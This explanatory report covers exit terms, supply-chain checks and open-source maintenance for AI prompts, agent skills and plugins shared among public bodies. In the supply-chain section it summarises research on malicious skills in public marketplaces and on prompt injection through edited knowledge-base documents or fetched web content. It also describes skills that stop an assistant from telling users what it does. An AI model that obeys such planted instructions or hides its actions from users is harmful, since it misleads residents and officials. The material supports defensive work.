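Exit terms are the parts of a contract that let a buyer keep its data, prompts and know-how when it leaves a supplier. For US federal agencies, the main guidance is memo M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, and several of its terms would have helped in some of these episodes.

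| Term | What it gives the agency | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Portable data and models | Its material in a form that another system can use | The Claude ban, and the end of a discount |
| Knowledge transfer | The supplier's account of how it set up and adjusted the system | The ban, especially where a contractor had built the system |
| Clear licences and ownership | The right to reuse data, code and other work from the contract | The ban, by letting a new contractor take over the code |
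| Transparent pricing | A view of later costs before staff come to depend on the tool | The end of a discount |
| Continued testing | The ability to check performance throughout the contract | A retired model version |
| Notice of new AI features | A warning before the supplier changes the product | A retired version, in part, if the change brings in a new model |
| Access after the contract closes | Continuing rights to data and to products made from it | The ban |

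None of these terms would have kept Fable 5 running in June. They bind the supplier, and Anthropic could not have honoured a promise of continued service without breaking the export order. The AI contract clause that GSA produced in autumn 2026 has the same limit, because a purchase contract cannot override export law. At most, the clause could make switching to a replacement quicker.

A promise of help during a transition would also have added little in February, because Amodei had offered such help and Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. The civilian agencies lost Claude quickly because their own leaders blocked it. Contract terms that reduce the work of rebuilding would have helped them more, but the memo's guidance covers new purchases from autumn 2025, and Anthropic had made its agreements with the Pentagon and GSA in July and August of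 that year.

The memo also excludes AI in national security systems, so it would not have applied to the classified work that the Pentagon took longest to move. It exempts ordinary commercial products that happen to contain AI, such as word processors. Many officials first use a shared model through such a product, and their departments may have no AI exit terms for it.

Contracts for shared components should describe what the supplier must return more precisely than "data". A supplier could return every document in a knowledge base but keep the search index, or hand over an index that works only with its own search model. The buyer should ask for the original documents, the rules for splitting them into passages and the list of sources, so that it can rebuild the index elsewhere. For a plugin, the buyer needs the code, the settings and a list of the systems the plugin may access. For prompts,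 it needs the current text, earlier versions, and the test questions with their approved answers.

A public body that copied its prompts from a public prompt library usually has no contract for them and doesn't need one to keep the text. Exit terms matter for the assistant that runs the prompts. If many councils use the same assistant, a joint contract could require the supplier to give them all the same notice and export format, and the councils could pay for a single trial move to another system. They would need to run the trial while the first supplier was still cooperating, because after an order like the one in June they may have no working system to compare with the new one.

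## What supply-chain checks can and cannot establish

A public body that leaves a supplier may be able to keep its prompts, plugins and documents, but it also needs to know that nobody has tampered with them. Supply-chain assurance is evidence about where a component came from, what it contains, who changed it and how they tested it. The case for sharing one component relies heavily on this evidence, because a bad change that passes the checks can reach everyone who uses the component.

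Suppose 200 councils share a prompt template for an assistant that advises residents on a benefit with an income limit. One line reads: "Compare the limit with the resident's income after tax." Someone changes "after" to "before". Residents whose income is over the limit before tax but under it after tax still qualify, but the assistant now tells them they don't, and some of them never apply. An attacker with a stolen password may have made the change, or an official who misread the rules. The new line is the same in either case, so nobody can tell from the text alone which of them wrote it.

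### How a bad change spreads

A live service gives all 200 councils the new line the next time they ask a question, but copies that councils took from a library before the change stay correct.

A bad plugin can do more damage, because it can act as well as advise. Many plugins are agent skills, which are folders of written instructions for an assistant, often with small programs it can run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that these programs typically run with all the permissions of the person using the assistant. A tampered skill on a benefits officer's computer could therefore read any file the officer can read. The officer's supplier may have done nothing wrong, since the tampering could be in a software package that the skill installs.

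Someone who can edit a document in a shared knowledge base can put a wrong figure into the answers of every assistant that searches it. They can also add text worded as an instruction, which a model may obey instead of treating as information. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.7% of skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills, fetch outside material such as web pages or forum posts. An outsider could influence those skills by editing that material, without access to the skills themselves.

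Security tools for ordinary code look for suspicious patterns, such as a program that reads a password file and then contacts an unfamiliar address. Instructions in plain English have few such patterns. "Reply only with the approved text" is a sensible instruction in a skill for a press office, but a malicious skill could use the same words to stop the assistant from telling the user what it is doing. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MalSkillBench* that the sign of malice is usually a mismatch between a skill's advertised task and the actions or powers it asks for. The altered benefits prompt has no such mismatch, because its job is to compare incomes with a limit, so a reader has to know the rules of the benefit to spot the error.

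### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Pattern-matching and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in a sealed environment stocked with fake passwords, and 762 did something that needed explaining, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers examined those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of the whole collection. More than half of the malicious skills came from one attacker who imitated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

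The true number could be higher because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that raised no initial suspicion. Each test run also lasted a minute at most, so a skill that waits an hour before doing harm would probably have passed.

Other counts give very different rates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco estimate that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the marketplace. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills and traced 81% of them to two accounts. A single campaign can therefore change the rate within weeks. None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill or how much they lost.

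These are open marketplaces with little or no vetting. Liu and colleagues excluded official collections and companies' internal ones, and none of the malicious skills in these studies came from a curated government library. The closest case, mentioned by Ou and colleagues, is a June 2026 warning from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The warning was about a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps.

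We can therefore infer very little from the rates about a curated collection such as the UK's AI Knowledge Hub. Selection seems to help. Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, though it warns that popularity is a poor guide to safety because attackers can inflate download counts. In a curated library, honest mistakes are probably more common than attacks. But an official who installs a skill from a public marketplace on a work computer takes the same risk as anyone else.

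### How well scanners detect malicious skills

Several companies offer scanners that check a skill before anyone installs it. Some apply fixed rules, while others also have a language model read the instructions and code together. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those that misbehaved as intended in a test run. Ou and colleagues used the 157 real malicious skills from Liu's study and 299 harmless ones.

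| Scanner | Malicious skills missed, large test | Harmless skills flagged, large test | Malicious skills missed, 157 real cases | Harmless skills flagged, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 64% | 10% | 93% | 4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 7% | 37% | 18% | 26% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13% | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | 2% | 23% | Not tested | Not tested |
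| VirusTotal | 78% | 0.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SkillLite | 13% | 5% | 26% | 5% |

SkillLite is Ou and colleagues' product, and its figures on the large test come from their own run on the same skills. It works with a language model small enough for an agency to run on its own machines, which matters if the agency does not want to send its code to an outside company. Ou and colleagues used the same small model for the other scanners where they could, which may have made some of them perform worse.

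A scanner's score also depends heavily on the examples used to test it. VirusTotal found only 22% of all the malicious skills in the large test but 88% of the 703 real ones, because most of the real ones delivered malware of a kind it already recognises.

Malicious skills are so rare that even a scanner as accurate as Sentry would raise mostly false alarms. If it performed as well on Liu's 98,380 skills as it did in the large test, it would catch about 154 of the 157 malicious ones but also flag about 23,000 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 150 would be real. A marketplace could not check that many by hand. A government library would have far fewer to check. If its 66 items were skills, the same scanner would raise about 15 false alarms, which one reviewer could clear in a few days. A small curated library can therefore use a scanner with a much higher false-alarm rate than a large marketplace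 can.

Scanners do worse when the harm is in the wording. In Guo and colleagues' study, the category closest to the altered benefits prompt is skills that put biased or false content into an assistant's answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 36% of these and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32%, but Sentry caught more than 91%. Only one of the 703 real malicious skills was in this category, so there is very little experience with such attacks outside the laboratory.

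Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026, *SkillsMetric*) built a scanner that analyses a skill without running it, and tested it on attacks they had created. It caught five of 12 prompt injections, all five of which contained code. It caught none of the 11 skills that damaged a user's files with ordinary commands, because legitimate clean-up tools use the same commands. These samples are too small to give exact detection rates, but the explanation for the failures is convincing. The altered benefits prompt would be even harder to detect, because it contains no code or unusual instructions.

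### Bills of materials and inherited parts

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's parts. For the benefits assistant, it might list version 4.1 of the prompt, the model, the search software and every package the plugin installs. If someone discovers the wrong word, a central team with up-to-date lists from all 200 councils can find out in minutes which of them use version 4.1. The list does not show whether version 4.1 is right, and it can be incomplete, especially when one component brings in others.

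In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1.43 million skills downloaded from public code repositories in June 2026. They found that 37% relied directly on another skill, a software package or an outside service, but only 1.4% had a field for declaring such dependencies. For the rest, a reader has to find any dependencies in the instructions and scripts.

Reuse is concentrated on a few skills. The 20 most-reused skills account for 14% of all links between skills. On a scale from 0 (every part equally popular) to 1 (everyone relying on a single part), the skills score 0.925. npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, scores 0.87 and was already known for its concentration. A fault in one popular skill could therefore reach many others written by unconnected authors.

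Most skills inherit few dependencies, but some inherit many. A skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 lists no packages, but it lists three other skills, which lead to further skills and together bring in 1,754 packages. Someone who read only the first skill would find none of them. Across the collection, about 72% of the npm packages that skills rely on come through another skill. For example, 1,495 skills list the file-deletion package rimraf directly, and another 5,160 inherit it.

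Ordinary software for producing bills of materials misses most of the dependencies in skills. Jia and colleagues tested five such tools on 500 skills whose dependencies two researchers had listed by hand, and the tools found between 11% and 18% of the dependencies. The test was somewhat unfair because the tools do not look for links to other skills or to outside services, but even for ordinary packages they found only 39% to 66%. A tool that Jia and colleagues designed for skills found 98% of all dependencies, though 8% of the items it listed were wrong.

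Names don't reliably identify skills either. Nearly 59% of the skills shared a name with at least one other, and skills with the same name usually had different contents. A council that records only "benefits-checker" in its inventory may not know which skill it has. It should also record the skill's source and its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one letter of the file changes.

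In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. Such a library makes it easy to switch between suppliers, so a council might install it to avoid depending on one of them. The council's access to every supplier's model then depends on the library, which may also handle the access keys for each. If a plugin installed the library, the council may not know it is there. A bill of materials that includes packages installed indirectly would reveal the library before an attack and shorten the search for affected systems afterwards, but it would not show that a new release was malicious.

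The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends bills of materials in a guide to open-source software that it issued to federal agencies on 30 July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), the guide advises agencies to choose actively maintained projects, keep an inventory of the open-source parts they rely on, follow news of weaknesses in them, and replace any part that has lost its support. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* reports that the guide calls open-source software "no more or less risky than other software". The advantage of open-source software is that agencies can inspect the code themselves instead of relying on a vendor's word. The advice on inventories applies equally to shared prompts and knowledge bases.

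CISA is more cautious about AI models that developers call open source, because a developer can publish a model under an open licence and keep the training data private. Without the data, an agency may not be able to tell where the model came from or whether someone manipulated it during training. CISA therefore tells agencies to treat such a model like proprietary software of uncertain origin, with stricter precautions. This weakens one argument for public control, because a government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep it running, but the model's bill of materials may still have a large gap where the training data should be listed. The gap is smaller for Switzerland's Apertus, because its builders documented its training data.

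### Signatures and pinned versions

A publisher signs a release by using a secret key to calculate a code from the file. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If an attacker changed "after" to "before" in a copy of the prompt hosted online, the check would fail and councils would know not to use that copy.

A signature establishes who released a component, as long as the secret key is safe, but it provides no evidence that the contents are correct. If the official who misread the rules changed the prompt and the central team signed it, every council would receive a wrong prompt with a valid signature. The same would happen if the attacker had stolen the key.

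Pinning a component means using one exact version until somebody chooses another. A council that had pinned version 4.0 of the prompt would still give correct advice after the release of 4.1. Pinning lets people examine a change before adopting it, but it also preserves old mistakes. A council that had pinned 4.1 would keep giving the wrong advice after the central team fixed it in 4.2.

Many skills cannot be reliably pinned to a version. Only a fifth of those in Jia and colleagues' collection state their own version. The researchers also traced axios, a JavaScript package that attackers had compromised in a documented incident, to 3,413 skills, 98% of which inherited it from something else they depend on. In cases they inspected by hand, they found installation instructions that named no version, so a computer would install the current one. Nothing in those instructions would have prevented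 a skill from installing the compromised release, but this does not prove that any skill did.

A pinned skill can also change its behaviour if it fetches instructions or code from a web address each time it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found this in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub. One popular skill, for the social network Moltbook, regularly checks the network's website for new instructions and installs them. Whoever runs the site could change what the assistants of its 1.5 million users do without altering the version a reviewer approved. The operator of an MCP server or a hosted knowledge base can likewise change what it provides while keeping the same address. A public body that wants a fixed version has to keep its own copy of everything the component loads, or get the operator to offer numbered versions.

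### Reviewing and testing one changed word

Software teams usually review changes by comparing the old and new text line by line. The comparison for version 4.1 would highlight one word. A programmer might well approve the change, since both versions are good English and neither affects the code. A benefits specialist with the regulations at hand would probably reject it. The quality of a review therefore depends on how well the reviewer knows the subject of the change, and many open-source reviewers are volunteers with little time. A language model could help if given the regulation to compare with the prompt, though it might also misread the regulation.

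Requiring two people to approve each change gives some protection against a stolen account, because the attacker would need to deceive or impersonate a second person. It gives less protection against a misunderstanding that both reviewers share. For example, if both learned the benefit rules from the same out-of-date manual, the second approval adds little.

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still works after a change. For a prompt, the test is a fixed set of questions with approved answers. Suppose 3% of residents have incomes over the limit before tax but under it after tax. A set of 50 questions chosen at random from real enquiries has a 22% chance (0.97^50) of including no such resident, in which case version 4.1 passes. With 150 questions, the chance falls to 1%.

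An easier check is to write questions about people just above and just below every limit, since one well-chosen question would expose the changed word. Testers should ask each question several times, because a model does not always give the same answer. But a pass applies only to the questions in the set and the model tested. The official who misread the rule might also "correct" the approved answer, and the test would then pass the wrong prompt instead of the right one. Someone other than the author of a change should therefore be responsible for the approved answers. Even a careful set of questions could miss tampering that affects only a narrow group of residents.

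### Staged release and urgent fixes

In a staged release, a few users get a new version first, and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose ten of the 200 councils receive version 4.1, and each handles 100 questions a week about the benefit. If 3% of its answers are wrong, the ten councils give 30 wrong answers in the first week. If people notice and report one wrong answer in 20, there is a 21% chance that nobody reports anything that week. After two weeks, the chance that nobody has reported anything is 5%.

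Running the trial for longer or in more councils makes it more informative, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence when residents cannot tell that an answer is wrong. The ten councils would learn more if a specialist checked a sample of answers each week. A trial can also miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions, such as the defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage.

Trying a release in a few councils first protects the rest from a bad change, but it also delays a good one. Suppose all 200 councils already have the wrong word and the new release corrects it. If ten councils try the correction for a week, the other 190 give 570 more wrong answers in the meantime. Delay is even more dangerous for a security fix, because a published fix can show attackers where the weakness is.

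In its guide, CISA tells agencies to apply security patches "as soon as practical", in Help Net Security's summary, and to automate patching and testing where they can. It adds that AI tools are finding more weaknesses and speeding up fixes, so agencies will have to decide more often how soon to patch. A binding order that CISA had issued to federal civilian agencies on 10 June partly answers that question. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that the order sets deadlines according to the risk each flaw poses.

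A central team could do the same for shared prompts and plugins. A fix for a weakness that attackers are already using might run in the first group of councils for an hour before wider release, while a change of tone in a letter might run there for a month. The team should release urgent fixes separately from other changes, because a one-word fix is quick to review and easy to reverse unless it is bundled with forty other improvements. Every council should keep the previous version ready in case the urgent fix is faulty, unless that version is too dangerous to run.

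### Recalling a bad version

When a check fails, the central team has to withdraw the bad version. It can restore the old line in a live service, and Prompt Commons' quarantine rule would keep the prompt out of new releases, but neither step changes the copies councils already have.

Malicious skills have likewise remained available after they were discovered. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills, and eight of them were still on ClawHub when Snyk published its report in February 2026. Jia and colleagues later found copies of one of the eight, clawhub1, in another developer's public collection, where other skills could still load it. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp, an MCP server that a security company had already exposed as malicious. Removing a component from a registry prevents new installations from that registry but does not remove it from computers that already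 have it.

A recall also leaves the earlier advice uncorrected. If all 200 councils used version 4.1 for four weeks, about 2,400 residents received a wrong answer. The councils can contact a resident only if the assistant recorded the prompt version with each answer and the resident gave contact details, which few people do when they ask a chatbot a general question. Otherwise, the councils can only publish a correction and hope the resident sees it.

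### One approval or many

Because all these checks cost money, councils may want to rely on one central team to do them. Suppose a central reviewer catches 90% of bad changes, while a council with less time catches 30%. With central review alone, a tenth of bad changes get through and reach all 200 councils, an average of 20 councils per proposed bad change. If each council instead does its own review and doesn't share its findings, an average of 140 accept each bad change, so central review is clearly better.

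Councils can do better than the central team if they share what they find. If ten councils review a change independently and any one of them can warn the rest, the chance that all ten miss a problem is 0.7 to the power of ten, or 2.8%, compared with 10% for the central team. If the ten councils review what the central team has passed, the combined chance of a miss is about 0.3%. Both figures assume that the councils do not all miss the same things. Ten councils that run the same scanner, with no benefits specialist among them, may catch no more than one council would. They should divide the work, with one testing income limits, for example, and another checking the plugin's permissions.

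Since 2011, the US government has relied on central approval of cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), whose principle is "do once, use many times". Before that, each agency vetted services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined how the programme handled GCC High, a Microsoft cloud package for sensitive government data.

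The Justice Department approved the package for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. Agencies could adopt the package throughout the review. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers. They started with the email service, Exchange Online, and according to one reviewer never got beyond it. In late 2024 an internal report described a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the package anyway, with a warning to buyers, largely because so much of the government already used it.

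Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its main representative said there was no standard for drawing the diagrams. Agencies could learn much less from the authorisation than they might have assumed, though it does not prove that the package was insecure. The case also shows the risk of reviewing a component after it has spread. Once hundreds of bodies depend on it, rejecting it causes immediate disruption, whereas the harm from approving it is uncertain and may come years later. A central team should therefore finish its review before the component spreads, or limit how many bodies can use it in the meantime.

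FedRAMP also relies on outside firms to assess each service. ProPublica found that the cloud companies choose and pay these assessors, and that the Defense Department uses the same arrangement. An assessor that gives harsh verdicts risks losing clients. FedRAMP recognised the problem and encouraged assessors to share confidentially any concerns they would not put in their official reports. A former reviewer said that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, did so in 2020, and that both had found it difficult or impossible to get the information they needed. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment.

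An assessment can be sound even if the supplier paid for it, and many industries pay for their own audits. But when bad news is shared privately, agencies that read only the official report may miss the most important doubts. Dudley (2026), who covered these problems for ProPublica, presents them in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* as a cautionary tale for agencies now adopting AI. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees left and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it approves cloud products at a record pace. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, says it now has stronger oversight.

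Public bodies that share a component can avoid the conflict of interest in supplier-funded assessments by paying for the assessment themselves. Councils, for example, can pool their money for a security test, choose the tester together and receive the full report. The report should name the exact version tested and list what the tester could not examine, including anything the supplier refused to show. If a supplier updates a live plugin every week, a yearly test covers one version in 52, so the councils would also need the right to see and test changes in between.

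## Who maintains the open-source parts

When a security test finds faults in a commercial plugin, the supplier's staff repair them. For an open-source plugin or prompt library, the maintainers do this work. Many are volunteers, and few have any agreement with the public bodies that rely on them.

### A maintainer's week

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, almost thirty years ago. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars and televisions as well as servers. Stenberg has worked on it full time since 2019, usually for 50 hours a week. In *The pressure* (2026), he lists the steps in handling a security report, which takes priority over everything else in the project. He has to verify the claim and judge how serious it is. If the fault is real, he writes a fix, finds out when the fault entered the code and publishes an advisory,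 while keeping the rest of the security team and the person who reported it informed.

Maintainers also do plenty of work unrelated to security. In *2027 Applications for Contractors are Open*, Barron (2026) asks for people to review code that others submit, sort bug reports and look after neglected parts of PHP, a programming language for websites.

If 1,000 public bodies use a plugin with one maintainer and each sends a question every two months, answering them at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours a month, which is most of a full-time job. The software was free, so none of the public bodies has paid for those hours. They also worry about liability. Open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty, but a council that answers to auditors and courts still wants someone to confirm that the plugin is secure and lawful. A volunteer who fills in a council's security and legal questionnaire gains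 nothing and may fear being blamed if an answer proves wrong.

A plugin with more users can also have more people who find faults and send fixes, but councils that adopted it because they lack specialists will send few.

### How many maintainers want to quit

*Burnout in open source*, a 2026 talk at the FOSDEM developers' conference, cites a 2024 survey of more than 400 open-source developers in which 60% had considered quitting. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*, which discusses a report by Miranda Heath, adds that 60% of maintainers work unpaid. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* gives similar figures from a late 2022 survey, in which 22% of maintainers had quit at least one project and another 36% had considered it.

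People who feel strongly about burnout may be more likely to answer such surveys. Giving up one of five projects can also be a sensible decision. Pay is only part of the problem. In the older survey, 38% said they earned too little to make the work worthwhile, but more mentioned competing priorities (54%), lost interest (51%) or burnout (44%).

Most projects have a single maintainer, as Stenberg told a conference audience. If a plugin relies on 20 such projects and each maintainer has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves that year is 88%. The plugin would probably keep working, but nobody would repair the next fault in the abandoned part.

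### How an attacker became a maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux, the operating system on most servers. Lasse Collin maintained it for years without pay. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone with more time. Those accounts probably belonged to the attacker using the Jia Tan name. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. By early 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and was publishing releases.

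In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service. Most of the malicious code sat in files that looked like test data, and the step that activated it was in the release package but missing from the public code that a reviewer would read. A month later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. The bad version had mainly reached test editions of Linux, so most servers were unaffected.

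A paid colleague would have made Collin harder to pressure, although the attacker's more than two years of good work might have fooled an employee too. The same approach would work on a prompt library, and the attacker would not need to know how to write a backdoor. A newcomer who spent two years retesting other councils' prompts would be an obvious choice as maintainer, and could then change one word in a benefits prompt.

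### More reports than people can handle

AI tools have made security reports much easier to write. In 2025 and early 2026, curl received so many worthless ones that it closed its bug bounty scheme on 1 February, as Stenberg recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg said that even then AI was finding flaws other tools had missed. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, a website for security reports, and from then on it received more reports, and they were better.

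Accurate fault reports can create more work for maintainers than false ones, because every real fault needs a repair. Suppose a project receives 30 reports a month and checking each takes two hours. If six are real and each takes another 12 hours to fix and announce, the total is 132 hours, or about one full-time job. If the number of reports doubles and half are real, the total rises to 480 hours, more than three full-time jobs.

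By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. It had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, with half the release cycle still to go. For the first time, Stenberg's wife raised concerns about his working hours. He worried about his teammates and thought he might soon have to cut back.

Curl's users faced much less trouble than its maintainers did. The team had rated every vulnerability of the past few years as low or medium severity, and the last severe one dated from October 2023. The number of vulnerability reports may fall once AI tools have found most of the faults in the existing code, but someone has to read them until then.

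### The PHP repairs of October 2026

About 71% of websites run on PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Barron, who heads the PHP Foundation, told Reuters that she was its only full-time staff member. The foundation also has 14 contractors, mostly part-time, and volunteers do much of the remaining work on the language.

In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. The audit found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. While fixing one of them, a contractor found another problem. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody knew at the time how an attacker could use this.

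PHP's security team drew up several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring outside programmers to change their extensions. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that work then stopped and restarted for months. The team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, and the few people who knew that part of the code well had many other duties. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making as well as its lack of resources, so more money alone might not have prevented it. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

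On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack based on the same weakness, and OpenAI independently reported the cause that day. The attack let a stranger run code on some servers without logging in. The repair became the top priority for the foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

The PHP team planned to release the fix on 22 October, together with one for a related flaw. Two days before, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the team brought the release forward by a day, and that Calif then published a video of the attack by mistake. Daniel Scherzer, one of PHP's release managers, sent out the changes after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). The volunteers who prepare PHP for Ubuntu, Debian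 and Red Hat, three widely used versions of Linux, were on holiday and dropped their plans to get the update out. Meanwhile, some European governments were taking public websites offline.

On 19 November, PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

Developers had known about the October flaw for two years but had too little time to deal with it, so Scherzer objects to the idea that AI simply found it. AI did help researchers turn a theoretical weakness into an attack, and it has filled the queue of reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes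 that ruling out a false crash report takes as long as confirming a real one.

The team also uses AI to check reports and spot duplicates, though a person decides every case. The team got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. The sole maintainer of a plugin for housing offices is unlikely to have such contacts.

### Retesting prompts that seem to work

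Plugins are code, so their maintainers get the same kinds of security reports as the maintainers of curl and PHP. Prompts attract fewer security researchers, but they need retesting whenever a model, a law or a data source changes. An outdated prompt rarely produces a visible error, so its maintainer has to look for faults that nobody has reported.

One person retesting five items a day needs 53 working days to check LOTI's London library on all four assistants. If each assistant changes its model twice a year, retesting takes about 106 days a year. If new benefit rates and tax limits affect ten items each April, retesting those adds eight days. Retesting would therefore take about half of one person's working year, not counting time spent writing new prompts or answering questions.

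Officials already do part of the work of maintaining a knowledge base, because they update GOV.UK guidance whether or not a chatbot uses it. But someone must still check that the search returns the new page instead of the old one.

### What happened to Redbox

Redbox was an AI chat tool built by the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a British government team. According to the Government Digital Service, civil servants could use it to summarise and redraft documents, including some marked "Official Sensitive", and could choose which language model it ran on. More than 6,000 people used it. i.AI published the code, and the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) adopted it. DBT had no other language model that its staff could use with "Official Sensitive" material.

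In October 2025 i.AI announced that it was closing Redbox, and in December it retired the code. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that DBT had by then spent two years adapting its own version, now called DBT Assist. DBT's own team therefore maintains the tool its staff use, while people who relied on i.AI's service had to find something else.

The open code gave DBT the right to carry on, but DBT could do so only because its developers knew the software. A small council would have had the same right but no practical way to use it. But even DBT can no longer expect repairs from i.AI, and its own improvements may not work in anyone else's copy of Redbox.

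Councils will soon face the same question with Extract, another i.AI tool, which reduces manual data processing in planning work. i.AI offered it to every local authority in England in May 2026. The team intends to publish the code before the end of the year, according to the UK government's *innovation and prototyping* page. Councils will then be able to copy and change the code, but before they depend on it, they need to know who will repair it in 2029.

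### Who could pay for the work

The Sovereign Tech Agency is the best-known public funder of open-source maintenance. From its start in 2022 to late 2024, it spent more than €23 million on about 60 projects. Its PHP audit uncovered real faults and led a developer to the weakness behind the October emergency. But the audit also showed the limit of paying only for audits, since the auditors finished in 2024 and the repair took until 2026. The agency has since added a fellowship that pays individual maintainers, which is closer to what PHP lacked.

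A government can also employ maintainers itself, as DBT does, or lend them to a project. Marcum argues in his FedScoop commentary that open-source software lets agencies send staff to help with a fault, whereas during the Microsoft outage they could only wait. Sending staff would work well for a plugin that the agency's programmers already know. It would have helped less with PHP, which was short of people who understood its inner workings, because nobody can learn those in the week of an emergency.

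Support contracts buy help in advance. Some of curl's team can work on it full time because customers pay for support. If 1,000 public bodies each paid £150 a year towards a shared plugin, they would raise £150,000, perhaps enough for two maintainers. A contract can also set response times and require the maintainers to retest the plugin when a model changes. But a body that pays nothing gets the same repairs. If only 100 paid, each would have to pay £1,500 to raise the same amount, and some would probably drop out too.

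Donations have the same weakness. Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page lists nearly 800 backers in a tier that starts at $5 a month. If each gave the minimum, they would raise about $48,000 a year. After the October emergency, the PHP Architect hosts discussed a proposal that each government and large company that depends on PHP should give $50,000 a year, which is about as much as all those backers would give together at the minimum.

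The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market, created the role of "open-source software steward" and gave it legal duties. A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. It must have a written security policy and cooperate with regulators. To the extent that it takes part in developing the software, it must also report flaws that attackers are already using. Regulators cannot fine it for breaking these rules.

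Manufacturers have had to report such flaws since 11 September 2026. The article on stewards applies from 11 December 2027, as does a duty that may help maintainers more. It requires a manufacturer that finds a fault in an open-source part of its product to tell whoever maintains the part and share any fix it has written.

The PHP Foundation probably fits the definition of a steward. Stenberg cannot be one as an individual, because a steward must be a legal entity, and curl belongs to no company or umbrella organisation. The Act gives stewards no money. It probably does not cover a plugin that a public body writes only for its own use. It probably does not cover a library of plain-English prompts either, because it defines software as computer code.

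### When some people are paid and others are not

Some open-source developers worry that public money will steer a project towards the funder's needs or drive volunteers away. Debian had a dispute over paying developers in 2006. A group that included the project's leader raised money to pay two release managers, so that the next version would come out on time in December. Other developers objected to paying two people when hundreds worked for nothing, and some cut back their own work. The version came out four months late, though Debian releases had often been late, so the payments may not have caused the delay.

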